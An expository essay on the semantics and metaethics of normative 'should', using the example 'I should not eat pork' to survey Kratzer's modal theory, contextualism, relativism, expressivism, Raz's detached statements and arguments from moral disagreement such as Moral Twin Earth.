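# "I should not eat pork": working out which norms a speaker's "should" refers to

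## What "I should not eat pork" leaves unsaid

Whether a sentence with "should", "must" or "wrong" is true usually depends on some body of rules, which speakers seldom name. Linguists have had a standard account of this dependence since around 1980. Philosophers still argue over how widely it applies, and especially over whether it applies to moral sentences. Psychologists and computer scientists study the more practical question of how a newcomer to a community can work out the rules from what people say. The newcomer may be a foreigner, a child or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text).

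A *norm system* is a body of rules that sorts acts into required, forbidden and optional. Jewish dietary law, a doctor's diet plan and table manners are all examples. A *norm-laden sentence* is one whose truth or acceptability depends on some norm system.

Suppose five people at a dinner each say "I should not eat pork". The first is an observant Muslim, and Islamic law forbids pork. The second is an observant Jew, whose dietary law forbids pork, shellfish and many other foods. The third is a vegetarian, who would say the same about lamb. The fourth is a man whose cardiologist has put him on a diet low in saturated fat. The fifth has no objection to any of the food, but his host dislikes waste and has already put a pork chop on his plate. If he has good manners in mind, what he says is false, because manners require him to clear his plate. The other four speak truly by the rules each has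 in mind.

Someone who wants to act on the remark, such as a cook planning dinner, has to work out which norm system the speaker means. A vegetarian will refuse chicken, but a Jewish guest will eat it if it is kosher. A heart patient may allow himself a slice of ham at Christmas, but an observant Muslim will not.

The cook also needs to know the *scope* of the norm, which is the set of people it applies to. The cook can't tell this from the word "I". A cardiologist's diet plan covers one patient. Jewish dietary law covers Jews, so an observant Jew can think a Lutheran does nothing wrong by eating bacon. Many vegetarians believe their norm covers everybody.

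"I should not eat pork" also leaves open whether the speaker accepts the norms. In *Metaethical Contextualism*, the philosopher Alex Silk (2017) imagines someone who says that Dwayne has to be home by ten, then calls his parents stupid and adds that in his place she would stay out. She states the rule correctly but rejects it. A lapsed Muslim could say "I should not eat pork" in the same spirit and then eat it. Philosophers call this a *detached statement*, one made from the point of view of norms that the speaker need not hold. A Catholic expert on Jewish law often makes such statements. A speaker who endorses the norms makes a *committed statement*.

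### Facts, ideals and the best worlds

The standard theory of "must" and "should" comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, Kratzer (1977) started from the remark that Maori children must learn the names of their ancestors, which a hearer takes as a statement about duty. In "it must be raining, look at those wet umbrellas", "must" concerns evidence. Kratzer argued that a single, relative notion underlies all the uses, rather than a separate meaning for each. A speaker can spell out the duty by saying "in view of their tribal duties, Maori children must learn their ancestors' names". If "must" already meant "must according to tribal duty", the added phrase would be redundant, and it is not. So "must" means only something like "must in view of such-and-such", and the context has to supply the such-and-such when the speaker leaves it out.

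In this early version, a set of propositions fills the gap. "Must p" is true if p follows logically from the set, and "can p" is true if p is compatible with it. This definition gives the wrong results when the rules conflict, because everything follows from a contradiction. In the survey *Priority modality*, Kaufmann (2026) recalls an example from Kratzer's article. The former heads of a kind of university in Maori society left several recommendations, including that the pupils practise striding and flying and that the pupils do not practise striding. On the simple definition, the pupils must then do everything, including things that no head ever mentioned. Kratzer tries to repair this in the second half of the article.

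Another difficulty arises with rules about what to do when someone has already broken a rule. If a city fines people for double parking and Robin has double-parked, then "Robin must pay a fine" is true. But in a situation where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks, so nobody pays a fine for it. A theory based only on perfect obedience therefore makes the sentence false. In later work, Kratzer solved this by separating the facts from the ideals. On this approach, we hold fixed that Robin has double-parked and then look for the remaining possibilities that come closest to what the bylaws require.

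A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, and a proposition is true at some worlds and false at others.

1. The relevant facts form the *modal base*. They fix which worlds are possible: those at which every one of the facts holds.
2. A set of ideals forms the *ordering source*, and it ranks these worlds. World u is at least as good as world v if u satisfies every ideal that v satisfies. In symbols, with g for the set of ideals: {p in g : p is true at v} ⊆ {p in g : p is true at u}.
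3. The best worlds are those to which no other possible world is strictly superior.
4. "Should p" is true if p holds in all the best worlds. "May p" is true if p holds in at least one of them.

This is the simplified form that Kaufmann uses. Kratzer's own definition also allows for cases where worlds can always get closer to an ideal, so that no world is best. The simplified form also leaves out that "should" and "ought" are weaker than "must" and "have to", which is why one can sensibly say that Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated but doesn't have to.

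The second step ranks worlds without counting or weighting the ideals they satisfy. A world that satisfies two ideals ranks above a world that satisfies one only if the two include that one.

The ordering source cannot simply contain rules such as "pork is forbidden", because "forbidden" is one of the words that the theory is supposed to explain. Kaufmann discusses a similar objection, that actual legal texts are full of such words. A Dutch tobacco law, for example, states that it is forbidden to sell to people under 16. She answers that the theorist must work backwards from the text to a plain description of how things are when everyone complies. For Jewish dietary law, the description would include "no Jew eats pork", and for the cardiologist's plan, "this patient eats no pork". The ideal therefore specifies whom the norm covers. The four steps do not establish whether the speaker accepts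 the ideal, so a hearer has to find that out by other means.

### A guest, a host and one dish

A case with only two worlds is enough to illustrate the theory. A host has cooked nothing but pork for a Muslim guest. The facts allow only a world in which the guest eats it and pleases the host, and a world in which he refuses it and offends the host.

| Ideal | World A: he eats, the host is pleased | World B: he refuses, the host is offended |
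|---|---|---|
| Dietary law: the guest eats no pork | not satisfied | satisfied |
| Etiquette: the guest does not offend his host | satisfied | not satisfied |

If we rank the worlds by dietary law, B is the only best world. The guest eats no pork in B, so his sentence "I should not eat pork" is true. If we rank them by etiquette, the only best world is A, where he does eat pork, so the sentence is false and, by that ranking, he should eat it. He can therefore say, without contradicting himself, that by his religion he should not eat the pork and by good manners he should.

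If he means both norm systems at once, the two ideals belong in a single ordering source. World A satisfies one ideal and world B the other. Neither world satisfies every ideal the other does, so neither is better, and both count as best. It is then false that he should not eat the pork and also false that he should; he may do either. The ranking alone cannot give one ideal more weight than the other, so it does not yield the verdict many people would give, that a devout man's religion outweighs his host's feelings. Getting that verdict would require adding a priority between the ideals or supposing that the ordering source contains only the religious one.

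If the host also serves a lentil salad, a third world, C, becomes possible, in which the guest eats the salad, leaves the pork and offends nobody. By dietary law the best worlds are B and C, so "I should not eat pork" is still true. By etiquette the best worlds are A and C. The guest no longer has to eat the pork, but the sentence remains false because eating it would be just as polite. Under the combined standard C is better than both A and B, so the sentence becomes true, although none of the ideals has changed. A hearer who arrives late and sees only that the guest leaves the pork with a clear conscience cannot tell whether he followed his religion alone or also looked for a way to satisfy his host.

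Kratzer's theory determines what follows from a given modal base and ordering source. As Worsnip points out in *‘Ought’-Contextualism Beyond the Parochial*, it leaves open how a context supplies them, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that question.

### Why the sentence can be true from one speaker and false from another

The simplest reason the sentence can be true for one speaker and false for another is that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Suppose an observant Jew and her Lutheran neighbour both say it, and Jewish dietary law is the ordering source for both utterances. That law contains the ideal that no Jew eats pork, which applies to her but not to him, so what she says is true and what he says is false, even though the standard is the same.

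Circumstances can also affect whether the sentence is true. Under the standard "look after your health", a man's remark "I should not eat pork" may be false in March, when he is fit, and true in May, after a heart attack. Similarly, if everyone should keep their vows, a man who has sworn off pork for a year should not eat it, but his brother, who has made no vow, may eat it. In Kratzer's terms, the modal base changes in these examples while the ordering source stays the same.

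The remaining kind of case is the only one in which the norm system itself differs. Under dietary law, the guest with only pork in front of him should not eat it, but under etiquette he should, even though the man, the evening and the dish are the same.

People often confuse these, usually by saying that pork is "wrong for her but not for him". Silk warns that such informal remarks fail to separate the competing theories, and the pork sentence shows why. *Invariantism* is the view that moral "should" refers to the same standard whoever speaks. The five diners don't refute it, because an invariantist can hold that a single standard tells people, among other things, to keep faith with their religion and look after their health. The Muslim, the Jew and the heart patient then all speak truly by that standard, because of their religion or health. Silk allows for this position, noting that if the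 circumstances of the person under discussion determine which norms apply, the result is a kind of invariantism.

It is hard to say how far this explanation extends. An observant Jew might well object that the law binds her because God gave it to her people, not because of a general principle about keeping faith with one's religion. Still, as an account of when the sentence is true, the invariantist's explanation covers a good deal more than it first seems to. Challenging it requires two speakers who agree on all the facts, talk about the same person in the same circumstances and have the same kind of "should" in mind, but still give opposite answers.

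### Four accounts of the moral "should"

The qualifier "the same kind" is needed because every party to the dispute grants that "should" comes in kinds. Worsnip gives the sentence "You ought to pass the bread basket only to the right". In most settings this is a claim about etiquette, but in an odd enough setting it could be a (surely false) claim about morality. There are also "oughts" of French etiquette, Japanese etiquette, American law, ancient Roman law and even Mafia morality, far too many for a dictionary to list as separate meanings. Worsnip compares "here", which refers to Honolulu when said in Honolulu and to Moscow when said in Moscow. The word has a single meaning, which picks out a place once the speaker's location is given. Likewise, Silk, in *Normative Language in Context*, insists that theorists on all sides can let context determine whether a given "must" is about morality,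 evidence or something else.

They differ once the kind of norm is settled. Suppose the vegetarian says "Morally speaking, I should not eat pork", and a butcher agrees with her about how the pig lived, how it died and what else there is to eat. The vegetarian and the butcher then disagree only about what morality requires.

According to *contextualism*, the context in which she speaks supplies a particular body of moral norms, which become part of what she says. She is claiming, roughly, that the relevant norms, which condemn killing animals for food, require her not to eat pork. Had the butcher's norms been the relevant ones, the same words would have made a different, false claim. Silk compares this to "She won a medal", which is about Anna or Betty depending on whom the speakers are discussing.

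Invariantists reply that the subject has not changed, because her "should" and the butcher's both refer to the one moral standard. They think whether she is right depends on whether that standard protects pigs, not on how sincerely or consistently she holds her view.

*Truth relativism* is easy to confuse with contextualism, and older writers often used the word "relativism" for both. *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism* (Brogaard, 2008) distinguishes them. For the truth relativist, what the vegetarian says stays the same whatever anyone's standards are, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. On the usual theory, a claim is true or false relative to a world and a time; the relativist adds a judge, determined by the context of assessment. Her remark is then true when another vegetarian assesses it and false when the butcher does, and there is no further fact about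 whether it is simply true.

*Expressivism* starts from what people do with moral sentences. On this view, the vegetarian is mainly expressing her opposition to eating pork or her plan not to eat it. She is not describing any norms, whether her own, her community's or the correct ones.

Chrisman argues in *Metanormative Theory and the Meaning of Deontic Modals* that an expressivist can keep Kratzer's rule, even though it gives "should" sentences ordinary truth conditions. A theory of meaning needs some rule for working out the meaning of longer sentences that contain "ought" sentences, such as "If I ought not to eat pork, I ought not to buy it". But the rule does not explain why a sentence has the truth conditions it does. A sophisticated expressivist could say that it has them because of the state of mind it conventionally expresses. All these theories can therefore use the four steps above,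 though they differ on what fills the ordering source and what the speaker is doing when she relies on it.

### Whose norms, if the context supplies them

Contextualists must also say whose norms are in play. According to Silk's survey, James Dreier thinks they are the norms the speaker accepts, while Gilbert Harman, David Wong and David Copp look to the norms of a larger group or community. Stephen Finlay and Silk himself favour a more flexible approach, on which the relevant norms can differ from one conversation to the next.

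Whether the vegetarian's remark is true depends on whose norms count. If her own norms count, it is true as long as they prohibit eating pork, so she is unlikely to be wrong. If her town's norms count, and they allow eating pork, the remark is false even though she has stated her convictions accurately. If the norms of her vegetarian society count, it is true again. Since most people belong to several groups, a defender of the group view has to say which group's norms count.

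In Harman's version, the audience matters too. In Brogaard's summary, someone who says that Jane ought to return a book she borrowed is saying, in effect, that returning it is the course with the best reasons behind it, given that Jane has certain motivating attitudes which the speaker shares with the intended audience. The vegetarian and the butcher may both dislike cruelty without both objecting to slaughter. Whether her remark to him is correct then depends on what a dislike of cruelty supports in the case of this particular pig. She shares more attitudes with a fellow vegetarian, so she could be saying something different to each neighbour even though her own views are the same.

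On the flexible approach, the preceding conversation can determine which norms "should" refers to. If the butcher has asked what her society's rules are, her "I should not eat pork" is most naturally an answer about those rules, whether or not she still keeps them. If he has asked how she can watch him eat, she is more likely expressing norms she accepts herself.

In all these versions, the norms are ones that somebody holds. Worsnip calls such views "parochial" and notes that they are only one kind of contextualism, though most self-described contextualists hold them. A minority think that the context selects among objective moral standards, which are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, the vegetarian's remark is not true merely because she holds certain norms. This difference is relevant to the best-known objection to contextualism, that two people who each speak about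 their own norms no longer seem to disagree.

Worsnip proposes that some moral remarks are about local standards and others aim at objective ones, and that the speaker's intention determines which. That seems right about how people talk. It also means that the vegetarian's neighbour may hear every word and know exactly what food is on the table, but still have to guess her intention before he can tell what she has claimed.

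## A Catholic expert on Jewish law: stating norms one does not hold

People often guess which norms a speaker has in mind from the speaker's own beliefs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described two conversations in which this method fails. In one, an Orthodox Jew who knows little of his religion's law asks a Catholic friend, an expert on it, "What should I do?" He wants to know what Judaism requires of him, and the friend tells him. Both men know that the Catholic isn't saying what he himself thinks the other ought to do. In the other conversation, Raz is at a dinner party with a vegetarian and warns him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz isn't a vegetarian, and he doesn't believe that the meat gives his friend any reason to avoid the dish.

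If another vegetarian said the same words to the same man to express her own view of what he ought to do, her statement would be committed, whereas Raz's is detached. In *Detached Statements*, McBride (2017) works through both conversations to find out exactly what a detached speaker asserts.

People can state what follows from a body of norms even if the conclusion has never occurred to anyone. *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse* (Väyrynen 2022) makes this point, drawing on Raz. The Catholic, for example, could say whether Jewish law permits a food that came onto the market last week, before any rabbi had considered it. So a detached speaker isn't reporting anyone's beliefs, and "you should not eat this" can't be short for "Jews think you should not eat this".

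### Why Raz needed the distinction for law

Raz was a legal positivist. He thought that what the law requires is a matter of social fact, such as what a parliament has enacted, and that whether the law is good is a separate question. Yet lawyers describe the law with "ought", "duty" and "right", which people also use for morality. Landay (2023) reconstructs the difficulty this posed for Raz in *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language*. Raz believed that these words mean the same in both settings. If so, "you have a duty to pay this tax" looks like a moral claim whoever says it, and nobody could state what a bad law requires without endorsing it.

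Some philosophers accept that law is moral by nature. Early positivists such as Jeremy Bentham treated legal statements as plain descriptions of fact, and H.L.A. Hart claimed that "duty" and "obligation" change their meaning between law and morality. Mullins (2018) explains in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law* that Raz introduced detached statements to avoid all three views. In Mullins's example, a lawyer who thinks laws against abortion are wicked tells a client, "you have an obligation not to provide an abortion". On Raz's view, "obligation" has its ordinary meaning here, but the lawyer speaks from the point of view of someone who accepts the law.

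The distinction also answers the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's claim that nobody can call a norm both legally valid and morally invalid without contradiction. According to Carpentier's *Legal Statements*, Raz could reply that such a speaker makes a detached statement about the law and a committed one about morality. The lawyer can therefore tell her client what his obligation is and also say that the law is immoral.

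It is less clear whose point of view a detached lawyer adopts. Raz's answer was the "legal man", an imaginary person whose moral beliefs match the law exactly and who has worked out all its consequences. Landay objects that no such person is possible, because the law often has no settled consequence. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company*, for example, a passenger sued after a theft from his cabin. Innkeepers were liable for thefts from guests' rooms, and railways were not liable for thefts from sleeping berths, but no statute or precedent dealt with steamboats.

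This objection seems to me too strong for the easy cases, because the Catholic can report a settled rule without imagining someone who knows all the other rules.

The expert's being Catholic matters more in hard cases. McBride grants that interpreting rabbinical law may require moral judgement, and when it does, the expert's own values can influence an answer that is meant to be detached.

### Does the "ought" hide an "if"?

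The Catholic takes for granted that his friend wants to live as an Orthodox Jew. One proposal is that this assumption is part of what he says. Suppose he answered, "You ought to keep separate dishes for meat and milk." Write I for "you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism", D for "you keep separate dishes" and O for "ought". The proposal is that he meant:

I → O(D): if you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you ought to keep separate dishes.

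McBride rejects this reading because it lets an intention create a duty. If the conditional is true and the man has the intention, it follows that he ought to keep separate dishes, full stop. He would have acquired a duty just by making up his mind. McBride therefore puts the "ought" over the whole conditional:

O(I → D): you ought to make it the case that, if you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you keep separate dishes.

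This forbids only the combination of intending to follow Orthodox Judaism and not keeping separate dishes. The man can avoid it by buying a second set of plates or by giving up the intention. In some of the best possible worlds, he has left his religion and owns one set of plates. O(D) requires that he keep separate dishes in all the best worlds, so it doesn't follow, even if he actually intends to stay Orthodox.

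McBride tests the analysis on the claim that you ought, if you intend to be a serial killer, to murder several people. No duty to murder follows from this, but it seems odd that a person could satisfy a requirement equally well by dropping the plan or by carrying it out. McBride answers that the norm against murder also applies and overrides this one, so all things considered the would-be killer ought to drop his intention. A psychopath who can't drop it can satisfy the requirement only by killing. McBride says he ought to violate the requirement instead, by keeping the intention and killing nobody. In the same way, moral norms determine whether the Jewish friend should buy the plates, reconsider his faith or live with the inconsistency.

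That deals with the murders, but the analysis has other problems. McBride derives the force of the wide conditional from rationality, which requires a person's intentions to fit together. The philosopher John Broome, on whom he relies, admits that he can't find an argument that rationality is normative. McBride replies that the requirement at least sets a standard of correctness, and that Broome's failure to find an argument doesn't show that none exists. Still, the Catholic was only answering a question about plates, and it would be strange if he had thereby taken a position on why anyone should be rational.

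McBride also has to say that committed and detached speakers assert different things. If the man also asks his rabbi, who uses the same words, the rabbi asserts O(D) and the Catholic asserts O(I → D). But the man would more naturally say they told him the same thing.

The vegetarian example raises a separate question, which is whether "You should not eat this dish" tells him anything beyond what is in it, since he already knows that vegetarians don't eat meat. McBride imagines a dish with disguised meat and argues that the speaker is also telling the vegetarian that eating it would conflict with his intention, but not that eating it would be morally wrong.

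### The same "should" with other norms

A contextualist can do without a hidden "if" by saying that the Catholic takes his ordering source, the set of ideals that ranks the possibilities, from Jewish law. Silk (2019), in *Normativity in Language and Law*, describes how a hearer can work this out by presuming that a cooperative speaker is trying to answer the question under discussion. The Jewish friend asked about his own religion, so the reply answers his question only if it refers to Jewish norms.

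The speaker's own way of life doesn't affect which norms "should" refers to. In Väyrynen's example, "You ought to abstain from premarital sex" is plausibly true in a discussion of how to live as a Roman Catholic and false in one about sensory pleasure, whoever says it.

According to Silk, a committed speaker presents the norms he relies on as ones for everyone in the conversation to accept. The meat-eater relies on the vegetarian's norms and need not invite anyone else to share them. He may still want his friend to act on the warning, perhaps because he thinks people should live by their own convictions about meat. In that case he is committed to a norm about respecting convictions, but not to one that forbids meat.

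Mullins starts from the same semantics and explains why hearers so often assume that a speaker endorses the norms. The explanation relies on what the philosopher Paul Grice called an implicature, which is something a speaker suggests although the words don't strictly mean it. Someone who says "some of the guests are leaving", for example, suggests that not all are. According to Mullins, "ought" normally carries the implicature that the speaker endorses the rules in question, because people mostly use the word to guide one another. Anyone who tells a visitor to take his hat off in church usually approves of the custom, and it would be tedious to say so every time.

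A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. In Mullins's example, a friend says that legally you ought to inform the police, then adds that he doesn't mean you have any reason to do it. He could instead add that you do have good reason, without repeating himself. If endorsement were part of the meaning, the first addition would contradict what he said and the second would repeat it. The Catholic doesn't need to add anything, because his friend knows his religion.

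On this account, the rabbi and the Catholic assert the same thing about the plates, but only the rabbi also conveys that he accepts the rule. This fits the conversation better than McBride's analysis does. However, Mullins's test sentences contain "legally" or "legal", which already specify the norm system, so they don't show that a speaker can as easily use a moral "ought" and deny accepting the norm behind it.

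### Can anyone make a moral judgement without meaning it?

*Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* presses exactly this point.

The 2022 paper starts from G. E. Moore's observation that it is absurd to say "It's raining but I don't believe that it is raining", although both halves could be true. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare based a test on a similar absurdity. If a speaker can say "you ought to" and immediately disown the judgement without sounding absurd, the "ought" was not a moral one. Raz's meat-eater can add that he sees nothing wrong with eating meat, so by Hare's test he has made no moral judgement and has only said what follows from vegetarianism.

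This threatens Raz's argument about law. He claimed that people can make detached moral statements too, so being able to state a law without endorsing it doesn't show that legal and moral "oughts" differ in meaning. Silk also doubts that it helps to call detached statements normative when they neither direct anyone nor express the speaker's view. Väyrynen replies that they still concern standards by which people can be criticised, unlike sentences about trees or heights. Much of this dispute is about the word "normative". Experiments could test whether people really find it absurd to disown a moral statement.

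*Moral and Moorean Incoherencies* (Soria-Ruiz and Franzén, 2023) reports four online studies with native English speakers. Each participant saw 16 sentences in random order and said whether each made sense. Half were about the speaker ("Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it") and half about someone else ("Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it"). Besides murder, the sentences mentioned volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified "what she did", so that strong feelings about one act would not decide the result.

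| Study | What the speaker disowns | Recruited | Analysed | Response to the sentences about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | the belief that the act is wrong, or that it is common | 80 | 49 | worse than those about someone else, with no significant difference between "wrong" and "common" |
| 1 | disapproval of the act | 80 | 48 | acceptance no different from chance |
| 2 | disapproval, with "under any circumstance" added | 100 | 53 | acceptance below chance |
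| 3 | disapproval, with "that's my opinion" added | 60 | 54 | acceptance below chance |

Studies 1 to 3 also included sentences in which the speaker disowns the belief ("Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong"). In all three, participants accepted sentences about the speaker less often than sentences about someone else (p < 0.001). The gap was smaller for "disapprove" than for "think", so it is odd to call something wrong while denying that one disapproves of it, but less odd than denying that one believes it. Hare's test has a yes-or-no result, while the oddness found here is a matter of degree.

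The added phrases help explain the difference. "Under any circumstance" had no detectable effect on the gap for "disapprove" (p = 0.83 for the comparison with Study 1), but "that's my opinion" widened it (p = 0.002). Soria-Ruiz and Franzén infer that some participants in Study 1 took "wrong" to mean wrong in the eyes of society, which "that's my opinion" rules out. The philosopher Jack Woods had objected that this reading should then also make "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong" acceptable. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén reply that hearers find it hard to give one word two readings within a sentence, as in "Mary is tall but I don't think she is tall".

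In Studies 1 to 3, the researchers excluded participants who didn't respond to the "think" sentences as expected. This almost guarantees a large gap for "think" among those who remained and may exaggerate the contrast with "disapprove". The rule also removed 32 of 80 people in Study 1 but only 6 of 60 in Study 3, so the two groups may have differed in more than the phrase they read.

Even so, the results suggest that detached uses of "wrong" exist but that hearers don't readily interpret the word that way. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén tested no other moral word, and none of their sentences contained "should" or mentioned law or religion. Mullins's examples suggest that legal statements are easier to disown, and the Catholic's religious "should" needs no disclaimer. If that is right, a stranger who says "Eating pork is wrong" gives fairly good evidence of his own attitude. "You should not eat pork"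 is weaker evidence, especially when he says it to someone whose religion forbids pork.

### What a learner can go by

Someone who overheard the Catholic and knew only his religion might wrongly conclude that Catholics must keep separate dishes, or might wrongly ignore his answer because she assumes a Catholic can't be an authority on Jewish law. The question he is answering is a better guide to which norms he means, and it would be just as good a guide if the man had asked an AI assistant instead. When nobody has asked a question, the addressee's known commitments help. Raz's vegetarian says nothing before the warning, but everyone at the table knows he doesn't eat meat.

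The speaker's values can still help rule out a committed reading. Väyrynen imagines himself saying, in a discussion of capitalism, "We ought to prioritize profit over workers' interests." A listener who has followed the conversation, or noticed the pins on his jacket, will know that he is a critic of capitalism and is stating what capitalism demands.

Phrases such as "according to" are the most explicit cue that a statement is detached, but they are fallible. If a hearer can naturally add "according to Jewish law", the statement is probably detached. But Väyrynen gives the example of a doorman who says, "According to the rules of our club, patrons may not wear sneakers." The doorman describes the rules as if from outside, even though he enforces them.

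Suppose a non-Muslim host with a pork chop on his own plate tells a guest, "You should not eat pork." If the guest is a Muslim who has just asked whether he can have the dumplings, his question and his religion both suggest that the host means Islamic law. A child at the table can learn from this that the rule applies to the guest, but she has no reason to think that the host accepts it for himself or that she must give up her own dumplings. If the guest had instead asked how to lower his cholesterol, the host would more likely be talking about the guest's health, and the same advice might well apply to the guest's Christian neighbour with high cholesterol.

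The host's own habits are most misleading when they happen to agree with what he says. Suppose he is an observant Jew and has no pork in the house. The child may think he is passing on his own rule, but Jewish law doesn't bind his Muslim guest, and he is still speaking from the point of view of Islamic law. If she attributes the remark to Jewish law, she will correctly expect the guest to refuse pork, but she will also wrongly expect the guest to refuse halal beef in a cream sauce.

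## Two cultures disagree about what is wrong

The Catholic who explains Jewish law does not contradict people who follow other rules. A Methodist who eats cheeseburgers with a clear conscience has no reason to disagree with him, because both know he is describing Jewish rules. But two people who each speak for themselves about the same act may contradict each other.

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, describe such a pair. A man named Dylan has tested the sharpness of his new knife by stabbing a passer-by at random. Jim, an American, says that what Dylan did is morally wrong. Yör, who comes from a very different culture, replies, "No, what Dylan did isn't morally wrong." Exchanges like this are the basis of the best-known argument against contextualism, the view that the context of utterance supplies the norms:

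1. Jim and Yör disagree.
2. If they disagree, their claims have *exclusionary content*, which means that at least one of the claims must be incorrect.
3. If "wrong" refers to the norms of the speaker or of his culture, both claims can be correct.
4. So "wrong" does not refer to the norms of the speaker or of his culture.

Step 3 is easiest to see with "here", which everyone agrees depends on context. Kara, in Australia, says "It's raining here", and Tim, in Boston, says "It's not raining here". Both can be right. Nobody would say that they disagree, and Tim would sound confused if he began with "No". But when Gabe says that 3,677 is a prime number and Amanda says that it isn't, one of them must be wrong, and Amanda can naturally begin with "No". Jim and Yör sound like Gabe and Amanda, but if "wrong" worked as "here" does, they ought to sound like Kara and Tim.

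The step also requires the two bodies of norms to give opposite verdicts. Suppose two people in different places argue over whether the speed of light "here" is 186,000 miles per second. They can't both be right, even though "here" refers to a different place for each, because light travels at the same speed in both. Likewise, a contextualist could hold that Yör's norms forbid the stabbing just as Jim's do, and that Yör has misjudged them.

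Step 2 can't rest on a general rule that all disagreement involves exclusionary content. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, but neither has made a claim that could be false. If Cody says that John ate some of the cookies and Sally says "No, John ate all of the cookies", both claims are true if he ate them all. Sally is objecting to the suggestion that he left some. Defenders of the argument can reply that these cases have special explanations, and that no similar explanation seems to apply to Jim and Yör. The best explanation of the two men's disagreement is then that their claims can't both be true. Khoo and Knobe call this the exclusion inference and trace it through a century of work, from G. E. Moore onwards. Its strength depends on how weak the alternative explanations are.

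### A missionary and a second Earth

R. M. Hare gave an early version of the argument in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". He applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. Hare thought that the two sides disagree about whom to admire, because both use the word to commend people, so a better translation would not end their disagreement. If the word only described people, it would mean "gentle" when the missionary used it and "fierce" when the islanders did, and they would have nothing left to argue about once they noticed the difference.

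In the early 1990s Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this into a more exact thought experiment, *Moral Twin Earth*. Their target was the philosopher Richard Boyd, who thought that moral facts are objective, natural facts. To explain how a word such as "right" comes to refer to a natural property, Boyd borrowed the theory that a word refers to whatever causally regulates people's use of it, which works well for "water". In an example from *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), if people's practices of praise and blame ultimately respond to whether acts maximise happiness, then "right" refers to the property of maximising happiness.

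The thought experiment is modeled on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says "This isn't water" and a local says "Yes, it is", they have nothing to argue about once they learn the chemistry, because they use the same word to refer to different substances.

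Moral Twin Earth has the same chemistry as Earth, and its people use "good", "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They judge acts, people and institutions with these words, give their judgements great weight when deciding what to do, and usually act on them. But their psychology differs slightly from ours, in that they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. As a result, a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose the property that regulates our use is having good consequences, and the one that regulates theirs is keeping to certain duties whatever the consequences.

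Suppose an Earthling says that it is right to break a promise to spare five strangers great misery, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't. By Boyd's theory, the Earthling has said that breaking the promise has the best consequences, the Twin Earthling has said that it violates a duty, and both are correct. They would therefore have no real disagreement, just as the two speakers had none about "water". Horgan and Timmons think that we would plainly see the two planets as having different views about what is right, so the theory that works for "water" fails for "right".

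Freiman (2014) explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* why this matters to a naturalist. If the theory gives moral words a definite reference, the moral facts will apparently differ between two worlds even though all the relevant natural facts are the same. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think any naturalist view the objection applies to is hopeless.

The same story works against contextualism if we replace "the property that regulates the speaker's use" with "the norms of the speaker's community". It is stronger than the case of Jim and Yör in one respect, because the Twin Earthlings have borrowed neither our words nor our norms. Yör is speaking English, so perhaps he has borrowed Jim's word along with Jim's norms and is misapplying them. The Twin Earthlings are fully competent in their own language, and they may know every natural fact that we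 know.

The argument is weaker in another respect, because the two populations never talk until somebody travels, and Khoo and Knobe restrict their discussion to people in conversation, where we can check whether "No" is an appropriate reply. The argument also depends on a reaction to a remote case. Some defenders of realism reply that the story leaves out too much detail and becomes less convincing when someone fills it in. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that the reaction is unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defend it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

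### What the translator goes by

Whoever compiled the missionary's grammar book had to choose an English translation for the islanders' word, and would have watched how they used it. They use it to praise people and to hold those people up to their children as examples. If they have another word that they use when they stop a child from doing something, scold a neighbour or decide what to do themselves, the compiler will translate it as "should" or "must", even if no English speaker would demand the same acts. If he wrote "customary on this island" instead, the missionary would mistake every rebuke for a description of local customs.

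A careful translator on Putnam's planet would not translate the local word "water" as our "water", even though the locals drink the liquid and wash in it, because the meaning of "water" depends more on what the substance is than on what people do with it. With "should", the practical role seems to matter more than which acts people apply the word to.

A contextualist can accept all of this. A French dictionary translates "je" as "I" because both words refer to whoever is speaking, even though they refer to different people when a Frenchwoman and an Englishman use them. Similarly, the islanders' word can share the meaning of "should" and still refer to different norms. The translator's choice shows that practical role is part of what makes a word a "should", but leaves open whether that role also makes all such words refer to one standard. The contextualist's comparison is weaker here, because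 the missionary and the islanders do seem to disagree, whereas a Frenchwoman who says that she is hungry doesn't disagree with an Englishman who says that he isn't.

The word's role also doesn't fully determine its meaning. The islanders presumably scold children for eating rudely as well as for stealing. The translator can tell from the scolding that the word is some kind of "should", but he has to look at the acts themselves and the reasons people give to find out whether it concerns manners, religion or morality.

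### What people say about Jim and Yör

Philosophers long assumed that ordinary people think someone must be wrong in a moral disagreement. Early studies supported this. In a 2008 study by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, participants judged in 70% of their answers about moral questions that a fellow participant who held the opposite view was mistaken. In a 2004 study by Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues, all the five- and seven-year-olds, and 94% of the nine-year-olds, said that only one of two girls could be right about whether it is okay to hit other children.

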